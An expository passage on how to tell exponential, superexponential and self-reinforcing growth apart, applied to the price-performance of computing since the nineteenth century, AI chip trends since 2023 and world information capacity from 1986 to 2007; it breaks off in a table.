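# Measuring whether computing capacity and knowledge grow exponentially and reinforce themselves

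## What exponential and self-reinforcing growth mean, and how data can show them

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year. A quantity growing this way doubles in the same length of time whether it is small or large, as money does at a fixed rate of compound interest. People have applied the idea to computing since 1965, when the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Others have since extended his rule to almost every measure of computer hardware (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, 2011). People often say that human knowledge grows exponentially too.

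The claim that growth is exponential usually comes with a second claim, that the growth reinforces itself. The argument is that better computers help engineers design better computers, and existing knowledge helps scientists discover more, so progress keeps getting faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. Growth is self-reinforcing when having more of a quantity causes it to increase further. The two claims need separate evidence because self-reinforcing growth can follow many curves, including one whose percentage growth rate falls every year, and a quantity can grow exponentially without feedback.

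### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic plots

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over a period divided by its size. A country of 50 million people that adds one million in a year grows by 2%. If the rate stays the same, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the rate. As a rule of thumb, 70 divided by the percentage rate gives the doubling time, so a quantity growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one growing at 35% in about two. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, put world population growth in 2010 at about 1.0% a year, which gives a doubling time of 69 years.

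The rule fails once the growth rate changes, because a single doubling time then describes the curve at only one moment. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) gives a curve that takes 540 years to double from the year 1000, 490 years from 1100, and only 40 years from 2000.

A logarithmic plot is the usual way to see whether a growth rate is constant. Equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this plot, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. If the line bends upwards, growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate is rising and doubling times are shrinking. If it bends downwards, the rate is falling, even if the quantity adds more each year than the year before. On an ordinary plot these cases look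 much alike, because each seems to stay flat for a long time and then shoot up. The date of the apparent take-off depends on the scale of the axes.

### One equation for the main curves

A single equation covers most of the curves that matter here:

dx/dt = a·x^p

The left side is the speed at which the quantity x increases, a is a constant, and the power p sets how strongly that speed depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^(p−1). This rate is constant when p is 1, falls as x increases when p is below 1, and rises as x increases when p is above 1.

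Under the same equation, a quantity that has just doubled must grow by twice as much to double again. It also grows 2^p times as fast as before, so the next doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last.

| Power p | Curve | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant growth: the same amount every year | Takes twice as long |
| 0.5 | Quadratic growth: faster than constant, slower than exponential | Takes 1.41 times as long |
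| 1 | Exponential growth | Takes the same time |
| 1.15 | Hyperbolic growth | Takes 10% less time |
| 2 | Hyperbolic growth | Takes half the time |

Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. Suppose one quantity doubles every two years. Another also takes two years to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Its doubling times are 2 years, 1.8 years, 1.62 years and so on, which add up to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 years. The second quantity would therefore double infinitely many times within 20 years.

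The difference is hard to see at first. After four years the steady quantity is 4 and the accelerating one is about 4.3, a gap that a 10% error in the data would hide. After ten years they are 32 and 96, after fifteen they are 181 and about 9,100, and after eighteen they are 512 and about 3.8 million.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) says that some new limit must take over before the date when a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity, but that the curve can still describe the years leading up to that date well. He also shows that superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. If a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next, and so on, its growth is accelerating, but it stays finite at every date.

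The equation also leaves out the time that feedback takes. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the howl grows in steps. If every trip round a feedback loop takes a fixed time, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the quantity never reaches infinity, however strongly it responds to its own size. It can reach infinity by some date only if the trip times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit in before then. Shrinking doubling times are therefore good evidence of superexponential growth, but poor evidence that the growth is hyperbolic.

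### Why the shape of a curve does not reveal its cause

So far x has depended only on itself. Most real quantities also depend on something from outside, such as money or staff. Call that outside input I and put it into the equation:

dx/dt = a·I·x^p

If I grows exponentially at a rate g, and p is below 1, then x eventually grows exponentially too, at a rate of g/(1 − p). Economists who study research use an equation of this type, with human effort as the input. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve. In each row of the table below, x grows by 20% a year, with continuous compounding, until the outside input stops growing, at which point x equals 1.

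| Mechanism | Growth of the outside input until then | x ten years later | x twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback (p = 0) | 20% a year | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Partial feedback (p = 0.5) | 10% a year | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Full feedback (p = 1) | None | 7.4 | 54.6 |

Someone with only the record of x up to that moment could not tell which row it came from. The middle row causes the most confusion in practice. Its growth is self-reinforcing, because a larger x makes x increase faster, and the feedback doubles the growth rate that the input alone would give. But the feedback cannot sustain that rate alone. Ten years after the input levels off, the growth rate has fallen from 20% to 10%. Self-sustaining acceleration requires feedback strong enough to keep raising the growth rate without faster growth in outside inputs, which in this equation means a power above 1.

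The same difficulty arises with real data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares several explanations of why technologies get cheaper, using the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage per year, regardless of what anyone does. Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, because producers learn from experience. Wright's law describes a feedback, at least where lower costs bring more sales, while Moore's law does not. Yet the two forecast costs almost equally well, with Wright's slightly ahead.

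Costs can follow Wright's law even if learning has nothing to do with their decline. Nagy and colleagues credit Devendra Sahal with the algebra that shows this. If cost falls exponentially at a rate m and cumulative production rises exponentially at a rate g, eliminating time between the two formulas makes cost proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is the relationship Wright's law predicts. With m at 10% and g at 20%, cost falls 29% with each doubling of cumulative production. In nearly all of the 62 cases, production did grow roughly exponentially.

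Acceleration can mislead in a similar way, because a sum of exponentials with different growth rates is not an exponential. *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity*, a chapter of teaching notes, gives an example of two countries with constant growth rates. One has 200 million people and grows by 0.75% a year, and the other has 50 million and grows by 3.5%. Their combined population grows by 1.3% a year at the start and by 2.1% after fifty years. By then it has reached 579 million, compared with the 479 million that a constant 1.3% would have given. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz found that, in general, when the parts grow at constant rates, the growth rate of the total rises at a speed equal to the variance of those rates, with each part weighted by its size.

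On a logarithmic plot, such a total bends upwards because its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of the whole. A reader could easily mistake this bend for feedback. Plotting the parts separately, if the data allow it, is one way to check. The total can also never grow faster than its fastest part, whereas hyperbolic growth has no such limit. In the two-country case, the growth rate rises slowly towards 3.5% and levels off there.

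### The early part of an S-curve

No physical quantity grows exponentially for ever. The standard description of growth that runs into a limit is the S-curve, which rises faster and faster, passes a turning point and then levels off below a ceiling. Its best-known form, the logistic curve, multiplies the exponential equation by a braking term:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling. When y is at 1% of L, the growth rate is only 1% lower than it would be without a ceiling, and at 10% of L it is only 10% lower. Early data therefore contain a lot of information about k and very little about L.

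*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that more precise early measurements may not reveal where growth will stop. It constructs S-curves that grow exponentially until y reaches half the ceiling and only then start to slow. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are the same exponential while y is below 0.5, so even infinitely many perfect measurements in that range could not tell them apart. Sandberg and colleagues think real cases can come close to this. For example, the first buyers of a new product may behave quite differently from the last, in which case early sales hold no information about where sales will stop.

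Forecasters have fitted S-curves to unfinished growth and made poor predictions. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters repeatedly announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. A paper of July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect a total of 14.12 million people worldwide; by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues find that fits made before the turning point tend to place it close to the present and to put the ceiling at about twice the current level. They therefore advise reading such a ceiling as a lower bound in most cases.

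A straight line on a logarithmic plot is not evidence that growth will continue or that it will soon slow. Estimating the ceiling on growth requires other information, such as the physics of chips, the supply of electricity or the number of people who could ever use a product.

### Stocks, prices and units

Even a well-measured curve can mislead a reader who confuses a stock with a flow. A stock is the total that exists at a date, and a flow is the amount added in a period. If a flow has grown by a constant percentage for long enough, the stock grows by the same percentage, and more smoothly, because adding up many years evens out the bad ones. Otherwise, the two can grow at different rates. If a new factory adds 1 machine to an old stock of 100 in its first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, the flow is exactly exponential. The stock grows by 1%, 2%, 4%, 7.5% and 14%, which looks superexponential.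 This is the mixture effect again, with one part that does not grow at all. A stock can also keep growing quickly for years after the flow has stopped growing. A factory that has doubled its yearly output from 1 machine to 2, 4 and then 8 has made 15 in all. If output then stays at 8, the total still grows by 53%, 35% and 26% over the next three years.

The price of computing and total computing capacity can change at different rates. Price-performance is the amount of computing that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The capacity people buy in a year is their spending multiplied by price-performance, so if price-performance improves by 30% and spending rises by 40%, purchases of capacity grow by 82%. An 82% rise in spending would produce the same growth with no improvement in price-performance. A steep rise in total capacity may therefore come from an investment boom without technical progress,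 and total capacity may grow only modestly while prices fall steeply if few people want more computing. The unit being counted can also change over time, since a transistor inside a modern chip is a different product from one sold individually decades ago.

Dollars and chips have a natural zero, so doubling them has a definite meaning. Scores often lack this. Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 40 points every year improves linearly in Elo. Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out, so the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 26% a year. Both descriptions are correct, and more data couldn't favor one over the other, because they differ only in the choice of scale. "Exponential" is therefore informative for things that people count or weigh, but nearly uninformative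 for a score until someone explains why they chose that scale and not its logarithm.

The point matters for AI because infrastructure and agentic capability are growing at the same time. Infrastructure means chips, data centres, storage and networks, which are counted in units regardless of what the systems running on them can do. Agentic capability is the ability of an AI system to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program, and is mostly measured with scores. More infrastructure usually improves capability, but Ord argues that even with unlimited computing, it is unclear that current methods would succeed in fields where no program can check the quality of an answer. This is a reason to treat the two separately. One way to do so is to measure how much more agents can do with the same amount of computing as before.

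### Three questions for every case

A claim about a quantity's growth rate means little until it is clear what the quantity is. It may be a stock or a flow, a price or a total, a count or a score, one thing or a sum of several.

Several growth curves can fit the same data about equally well, so a long record helps more than a close fit to a short one in identifying the type of growth. For world population between 1850 and 1965, Hüsler and Sornette found that a hyperbolic curve fit better than an exponential one. For 1970 to 2008 they could not tell the two apart, and preferred the exponential because it is simpler. In their 2011 study of computing, Nagy and colleagues also found that rival curves ran close together through the years with data but diverged widely afterwards.

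Whether feedback could sustain growth alone depends on what happens to growth when outside inputs are held fixed. This is the hardest question to answer, because nobody holds the world's research budget fixed to test it. Historical events sometimes come close to such a test by changing an input for unrelated reasons. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. In peacetime, falling prices raise demand and production grows steadily, so the effect of experience on costs is hard to separate from the effect of time. During the war, military needs determined demand. Production of one Ford armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply the next spring, while the hours of work needed for each car kept falling. From data of this kind on more than 500 products and 152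 monthly series on productivity, Lafond and colleagues attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a trend that would have happened anyway, with large differences between products.

An input counts as outside only if the growth being measured does not feed back into it. Hüsler and Sornette describe a model in which population grows exponentially if technology stands still, and technology grows no faster than exponentially if population stands still. If each speeds up the other, both grow hyperbolically, so holding either one fixed would remove the feedback loop that causes the acceleration. Money spent on AI chips is an outside input as long as investors pay for the chips out of other businesses, but it is part of the loop to the extent that earnings from AI pay for more chips.

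## The price of a unit of computing, from the nineteenth century to 2026

The amount of computing a dollar buys has risen by a factor of several trillion since the middle of the nineteenth century. Kurzweil and others rest much of their case for accelerating progress on this record. It is long enough to show whether the percentage rate of improvement rose, but it is harder to establish whether cheaper computing caused prices to fall further.

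### From clerks to microprocessors

An adding machine from 1900 and a personal computer are such different products that comparing their prices directly tells us almost nothing. Economists therefore often price a basic operation, such as a calculation, instead of a machine. *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives the method's wide range as its main advantage.

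In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus applied the method to 253 devices, which he sorted into seven stages: people working by hand, mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators, relay machines, and computers made with vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

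No single test suits both that person and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. Up to about 1944 he compared how long machines took to add. For most machines from then until the 1970s he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which combines word length, memory, calculation time and the time needed to move data in and out. For later computers he used benchmarks, which time a machine on a fixed set of programs, such as chess, word processing and weather models. To get a cost per operation, he spread the price of each machine over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs.

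The early data are sparse. One source is a 1909 report by the Burroughs company, in which a clerk took nine minutes to do a calculation by hand and a minute and a half with an adding machine. Another is a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where an abacus champion took 75 seconds to do sums that took the US Army's best electric calculator operator 120 seconds. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, but this error is small compared with the change in price, which is a factor of several trillion.

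Errors could also accumulate in an index that chains together different tests. To check for this, Nordhaus had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, and compared its speed directly with a person's. The computer was 470 billion times faster by this direct comparison and 410 billion times faster by his chained index.

Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, so price-performance improved by an average of 21% a year. Nordhaus also estimated the rate for each decade, and the table converts his logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages.

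| Period | Yearly improvement in price-performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The growth rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although another of Nordhaus's methods gives about 3% a year, roughly the pace of the economy. Growth was clearly faster after the war, so the whole record is superexponential, but the acceleration was not steady. For four decades after 1945, growth slowed from each decade to the next, and then the rate more than quadrupled. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

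The price of computing also differs from the price of computers. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by about 21% a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by about 40% a year. Part of the gap comes from costs other than the processor. In late 2005, a Dell computer cost $809 and its processor cost $218. The rest covered disks, ports, software and assembly, which probably did not get cheaper as quickly.

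### What Moore's law counts

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, and Moore did not mention computing per dollar in his own versions of it. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi traces how its meaning changed. In 1965, Moore argued from manufacturing cost. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it had, so adding components made each one cheaper. Beyond some number, though, too many chips came out faulty. The number of components at which each one cost least was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

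In 1975, Moore counted the components on the most complex chips instead of the most economical ones. He attributed a 20-fold increase since 1959 to larger chips, a 32-fold increase to smaller components, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design. He thought designers were running out of such improvements, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. In the 1980s people began to quote a doubling time of 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied that figure to processor power and then to computing power at a fixed cost.

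These quantities can grow at different rates. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implies. The rapid fall in the price of computing began two decades before Moore's article, with machines that had no chips. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004, although the number of transistors per chip kept rising as manufacturers put several processors on each chip.

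### Nagy and colleagues' test of six series

In 2006 the researchers H. Koh and Christopher Magee published a database on three tasks: storing information, transmitting it and processing it. For each task they recorded technical performance and performance relative to cost, which gives six series:

- bits stored per unit of volume, and per dollar, from punch cards to optical disks;
- the data rate of cables, and that rate relative to length and cost, from single cables to optical fibre;
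- instructions per second, and per dollar, from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

Such series measure technical capability but not how widely people adopt a technology, as Magee (2007) explains in a set of slides. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each on a logarithmic plot and concluded that all six were roughly exponential.

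Nagy and colleagues, in their 2011 study, reanalysed the same data, keeping only the records, meaning machines that beat everything before them. They found two faults in the straight-line fits. The points did not scatter evenly around the line, and neighbouring points were not independent: a machine well above the trend tended to follow another that was also above it. Ignoring such a link makes a fit look more certain than it is. They therefore let the noise be correlated, with a correlation that fades as the years between two points increase, and fitted a more flexible trend:

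log y = (1/λ) · log(1 + λ(α + βt))

Here y is performance, t is the date, and α, β and λ are constants to estimate. Differentiating the equation gives dy/dt = β·y^(1−λ), which is the general growth equation from the previous section with the power p equal to 1 − λ. Growth is therefore exponential if λ is zero and hyperbolic if λ is negative. The doubling time changes by 0.693·λ years per year, so if λ is −0.1, it gets about 25 days shorter every year.

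In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential in every case. They could not reject superexponential growth, but that is a much weaker result. A test rejects a curve only when the data would be very improbable if the curve were true, so it can fail to reject several curves that contradict one another, as happened here.

One curve that had not been ruled out was a pair of exponentials joined at a break, with a constant growth rate on each side and therefore no acceleration since the break. Another was the double exponential that Kurzweil favours, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Nagy and colleagues compared the curves using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of six series, and the double exponential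 scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves.

The test therefore shows that doubling times were shorter late in the record than early in it, but not that they were still shrinking when the record ended. The estimated dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity are too uncertain to mean anything.

A hyperbolic curve would not prove feedback either, because Nagy and colleagues derive one from a model in which better computers don't help engineers design the next ones. In that model, an innovation needs many separate steps and arrives when the last is finished. If the steps are nearly independent, probability theory describes the likely arrival dates. Adding an assumption about how the costs of separate technologies add up then gives the hyperbolic curve.

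### Why single technologies can improve at a constant rate

Other researchers have concluded that technologies improve at constant rates. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, review this work, including direct measurements of about 30 technologies. They conclude that each technology improves exponentially at its own rate, with random deviations. They then estimate rates for 1,757 fields of technology, which together cover 97% of US patents, using how central each field's patents are in the citation network. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for one kind of network software. This method is based on the assumption that rates are constant, so only the direct measurements are evidence that they are.

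Singh and colleagues count the work of Koh and Magee and of Nordhaus as support for constant rates, although Nagy and colleagues found acceleration in Koh and Magee's data. The two groups may disagree partly because they model noise differently. Singh and colleagues favour a random walk, in which the effects of good and bad years accumulate and need not cancel out, so a long record can bend by chance. In the model of Nagy and colleagues, deviations from the trend fade, so a lasting bend is more likely to count as a change in the trend.

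The two findings can also both be true. Suppose mechanical calculators improve by 3% a year and electronic machines by 40%. Each makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The best machine available follows the shallower line until the two cross, then the steeper one. The upper edge of any set of straight lines can bend only upwards, so records taken across several technologies can look superexponential even if each technology improves at a constant rate. In that case, further acceleration depends on finding another technology that improves faster.

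### Gray's three eras

In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray divided the history of price-performance into three eras. He measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and divided this by the price of a system over three years. Price-performance doubled every 7 years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after 1985. These doubling times correspond to growth of about 10%, 35% and 100% a year.

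Nordhaus's rates agree well with Gray's for the two later eras, with an average doubling time of 2.1 years for 1955–1985 and about one year after that. For 1890–1960 the average is 7.0 years, exactly Gray's figure. But within that period, Nordhaus's series was almost flat until 1945 and then doubled about every year and a half. An era's average therefore depends heavily on its start and end dates. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story they like by choosing the segments.

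### Kurzweil's law and its critics

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people wrongly expect the future to resemble the present. He put the argument into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, because better knowledge makes better machines, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to V, because better machines help people learn. Putting the two together gives

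dW/dt = c·W

where c is a constant. This is full feedback, with a power of 1, and it produces ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, and lets them grow exponentially with time. Knowledge then follows a double exponential. In this model the acceleration comes entirely from the added resources. If they stopped growing, growth would continue at a constant percentage rate, so the feedback is strong but does not produce self-sustaining acceleration.

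Kurzweil also offers a version without outside resources, in which dW/dt = W + W·ln W. Here the growth rate rises with knowledge, so the acceleration would be self-sustaining. He bases the logarithm on an analogy with the value of a network to its users. He considers stronger feedback but sets it aside because it leads to infinite knowledge at a finite date and because the data match a double exponential. He chose the equation partly to match the curve, so the match is not evidence for the equation.

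According to Kurzweil, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. His fitted formula forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. That year a blog post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), added a new graphics card to his chart and found the trend essentially unbroken, with a doubling time of 0.93 years. But the post's own table is evidence against this, since it lists about 8 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000 for that card and 1.3 × 10^14 for Nvidia's H100 at its fastest setting. If an operation counts as one calculation, Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of roughly 80 to 125.

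A former chip designer who commented on the post saw a slowdown. By his reading of published prices, a hundredfold gain took the 6 years to 2003, then the 9 years to 2012, then the 11 years to 2023, so the doubling time rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. Coyle and Hampton (2023) also find a slowdown, starting in the mid-2010s, in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, which allows for new types of chip and for cloud computing.

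Tuomi raised a more basic objection two decades earlier. He argued that none of the common versions of Moore's law had ever described the industry accurately, and that its popularity owed a lot to flexible wording and selective data. The economist Arnold Kling, summarising him, puts the real doubling time closer to three years than to 18 months. Over 30 years, doubling every three years gives a thousandfold improvement, compared with a millionfold improvement at 18 months.

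Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used could never have existed. The first, which he used at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions per second. The second, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion. If the first cost $4 million and the two were 36 years apart, speed per dollar rose eight-million-fold, doubling every 1.6 years on average. That rules out slow progress, but two points aren't enough to tell whether the rate was constant.

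According to Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Tuomi and Kurzweil used the word "exponential" differently. Tuomi meant change at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil meant something much looser and wrongly took Tuomi to be saying that progress was linear.

Kurzweil had also written that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially, so Muehlhauser and Rieber checked several. In their data, instructions per dollar were still growing exponentially, but progress in memory was slowing. The capacity of new chips of DRAM, the usual type of computer memory, quadrupled every three years for 20 years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once. The price of SRAM, a faster type of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard-drive storage got exponentially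 cheaper for about 30 years. The trend in clock speed had ended for physical reasons, but this one was interrupted when floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat.

### Whether falling prices feed themselves

Wright's law, under which cost falls with cumulative production, offers the most direct test of self-reinforcement in the price of computing. Its formula is

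cost = A · X^(−w)

where X is the number of units ever made, A is a constant and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. For instance, *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, finds that 1% more payload ever sent to space goes with a 0.34% lower cost per kilogram. That makes w 0.34, so each doubling cuts the cost by 21%.

How much growth this can sustain depends on what buyers do. If they spend the same amount every year, the number of units they get is that amount divided by the cost, so

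dX/dt = (spending/A) · X^w

This is the equation from the previous section, with spending as the outside input and w as the power p. If spending is constant and w = 0.34, each doubling of cumulative production takes 1.6 times as long as the one before, so cost falls more and more slowly. Constant spending would make cost fall exponentially only if w were 1, meaning that cost halved with every doubling of cumulative production.

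Buyers may also spend more when prices fall. If yearly sales rise by ε% for each 1% fall in price, p becomes w·ε. With w at 0.34, sales would have to rise by about 3% for each 1% fall in price before the loop could sustain exponential growth. Above that, growth would accelerate on its own.

Estimating w for computing would therefore largely answer the question, but w cannot be estimated from the price record. Chip production has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and when production grows that way, Wright's law predicts the same costs as a steady fall over time. Singh and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why both laws fit the evidence so well. Telling the laws apart requires a sudden change in production, like the wartime one that Lafond and colleagues studied. Their estimate comes from military goods, however, and may not apply to chips.

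Other evidence on how much progress depends on effort is mixed. Singh and colleagues cite work by Magee and others which found that technologies kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. This suggests that progress depends less on effort than Wright's law implies. In the chip industry, however, inputs rose enormously. Jurvetson, whom Nagy and colleagues cite, observed that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. The number of researchers needed to keep Moore's law going also rose. Tuomi calls the industry a laboratory of endogenous growth, meaning that forces within a group of connected industries drove much of its development. Earlier chip sales probably paid for some of the new factories, which would make that spending part of the self-reinforcing loop. Nobody has observed how fast prices would have fallen if spending had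 not grown.

### AI chips since 2023

The research group Epoch AI has estimated price-performance for the chips that companies buy to train and run AI systems. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the combined rated speed of the chips sold by the money spent on them. Speed is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which is close to Gray's measure. On the fitted trend, price-performance improved by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

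Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and similar chips, and then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Either period would be misleading on its own, since the first suggests that progress had almost stopped and the second that it had returned to the pace of Gray's last era. Over a longer period, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, at about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016. That also works out at 49% a year over nine years.

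These figures do not test Wright's law. Epoch AI assigns most chips a single price for the whole period, so the data would not show a particular chip getting cheaper as its makers gained experience. Epoch AI also uses selling prices for Nvidia's chips, which include profit, so a change in Nvidia's margin would move the average without any change in technology. For Google's and Amazon's chips it uses something closer to manufacturing cost, because those companies had made their chips mainly for themselves. Spending in Epoch AI's data also rose about 16-fold between the first quarter and the last, as the total supply of AI chips grew rapidly.

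How far AI chips have fallen behind the pace of Gray's last era depends on whether his figure includes software. His chart shows a measure of hardware alone doubling every year, but elsewhere in the lecture he attributes the yearly doubling to hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40%, which together make a factor of 2.24. The table compares both readings with Epoch AI's trend, over the period Epoch's data covers and over a decade at the same rates.

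| Trend | Growth per year | Gain over 2.75 years | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray's last era | 100% | 6.7 times | 1,024 times |
| Gray's figure for hardware alone | 60% | 3.6 times | 110 times |
| Epoch AI's trend for AI chips | 49% | 3.0 times | 54 times |

The price-performance of AI chips fell behind a yearly doubling by a factor of about 2.2 in under three years, and at the same rates it would fall behind by a factor of 19 in ten years. It fell behind Gray's 60% a year for hardware by a factor of only about 1.2, and 60% lies inside Epoch AI's confidence interval. Nordhaus's series leaves out most of the contribution of software and still gives 84% a year after 1995, which suggests that 60% is too low for the hardware of that era. On this evidence, price-performance is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than in the 1990s, and nothing in the record since 2023 supports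 the ever-shorter doubling times that Kurzweil's curve requires.

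## The world's capacity to store, transmit and compute information, 1986 to 2007

The price of computing doesn't show how much of it people bought. Martin Hilbert, an economist by training, and Priscila López, a telecommunications engineer, tried to measure the world's total capacity. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) covers 60 analog and digital technologies, from newspapers and vinyl records to hard disks and supercomputers. Its totals are in exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and zettabytes (thousands of exabytes).

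### From a count of devices to a world total

For each technology, Hilbert and López first estimated how many devices people had and multiplied this by the performance of one device, adjusting for the lower performance of older devices. They took the numbers from more than 1,100 sources, including telephone statistics and manufacturers' specifications. Where a country had no data, they used one typical profile for rich countries and another for the rest.

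Measuring storage and communication requires a third factor, compression. The mathematician Claude Shannon defined one bit of information as the amount that halves a receiver's uncertainty. A file usually contains more binary digits than bits of information, because some parts repeat others or can be predicted from them. If a program can shrink a video to a sixtieth of its size without visible loss, the original held only a sixtieth of the information its size suggests.

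Hilbert and López therefore state their totals in "optimally compressed" bytes, the size the information would have if it were compressed with the best methods of 2007. A megabyte of disk space full of video counts as 0.017 megabytes in 1986, when they assume no compression, 0.33 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007. Suppose people own a million disks of 300 megabytes in 1993 and two million disks of 10 gigabytes in 2000, all full of video. The disk space grows from 300 to 20,000 terabytes, a factor of 67. The information grows from 100 to 9,000 terabytes, a factor of 90, because there are twice as many disks, each has 33 times the space, and the same space holds 1.35 times as much information.

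Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, explain that they used published average compression rates for text, sound, still images and video instead of measuring the information in individual files. They combined these rates with assumptions about which programs were common in each year. By their estimate, an Internet connection of a given speed carried three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986, which adds about 5% a year to growth. For analog media, they calculated how many bits would reproduce the signal, such as the picture on a television screen.

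Hilbert and López measured the capacity of computers in millions of instructions per second. They chose this unit because statistics were available, and they acknowledge that it can favour some processor designs over others. They did not adjust for better software because no statistics existed on which algorithms the world's computers run, or how often.

The totals for storage and computing measure what the world could store if every disk were full and compute if every computer ran at full speed all day. Hilbert and López estimated that actual use of general-purpose computers was 6% to 9% of capacity. For communication, they counted actual traffic rather than capacity, because a telephone or Internet network would collapse if all its users demanded full speed at once. In 2007, the average Internet subscription used its full bandwidth for about nine minutes a day.

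### Four growth rates

The growth rates that Hilbert and López published are per person. The last column below compounds them over the 21 years.

| Capacity | World total, 1986 | World total, 2007 | Yearly growth per person | Doubling time | Rise per person in 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 3.0 × 10^14 instructions per second | 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second | 58% | 18 months | 15,000 times |
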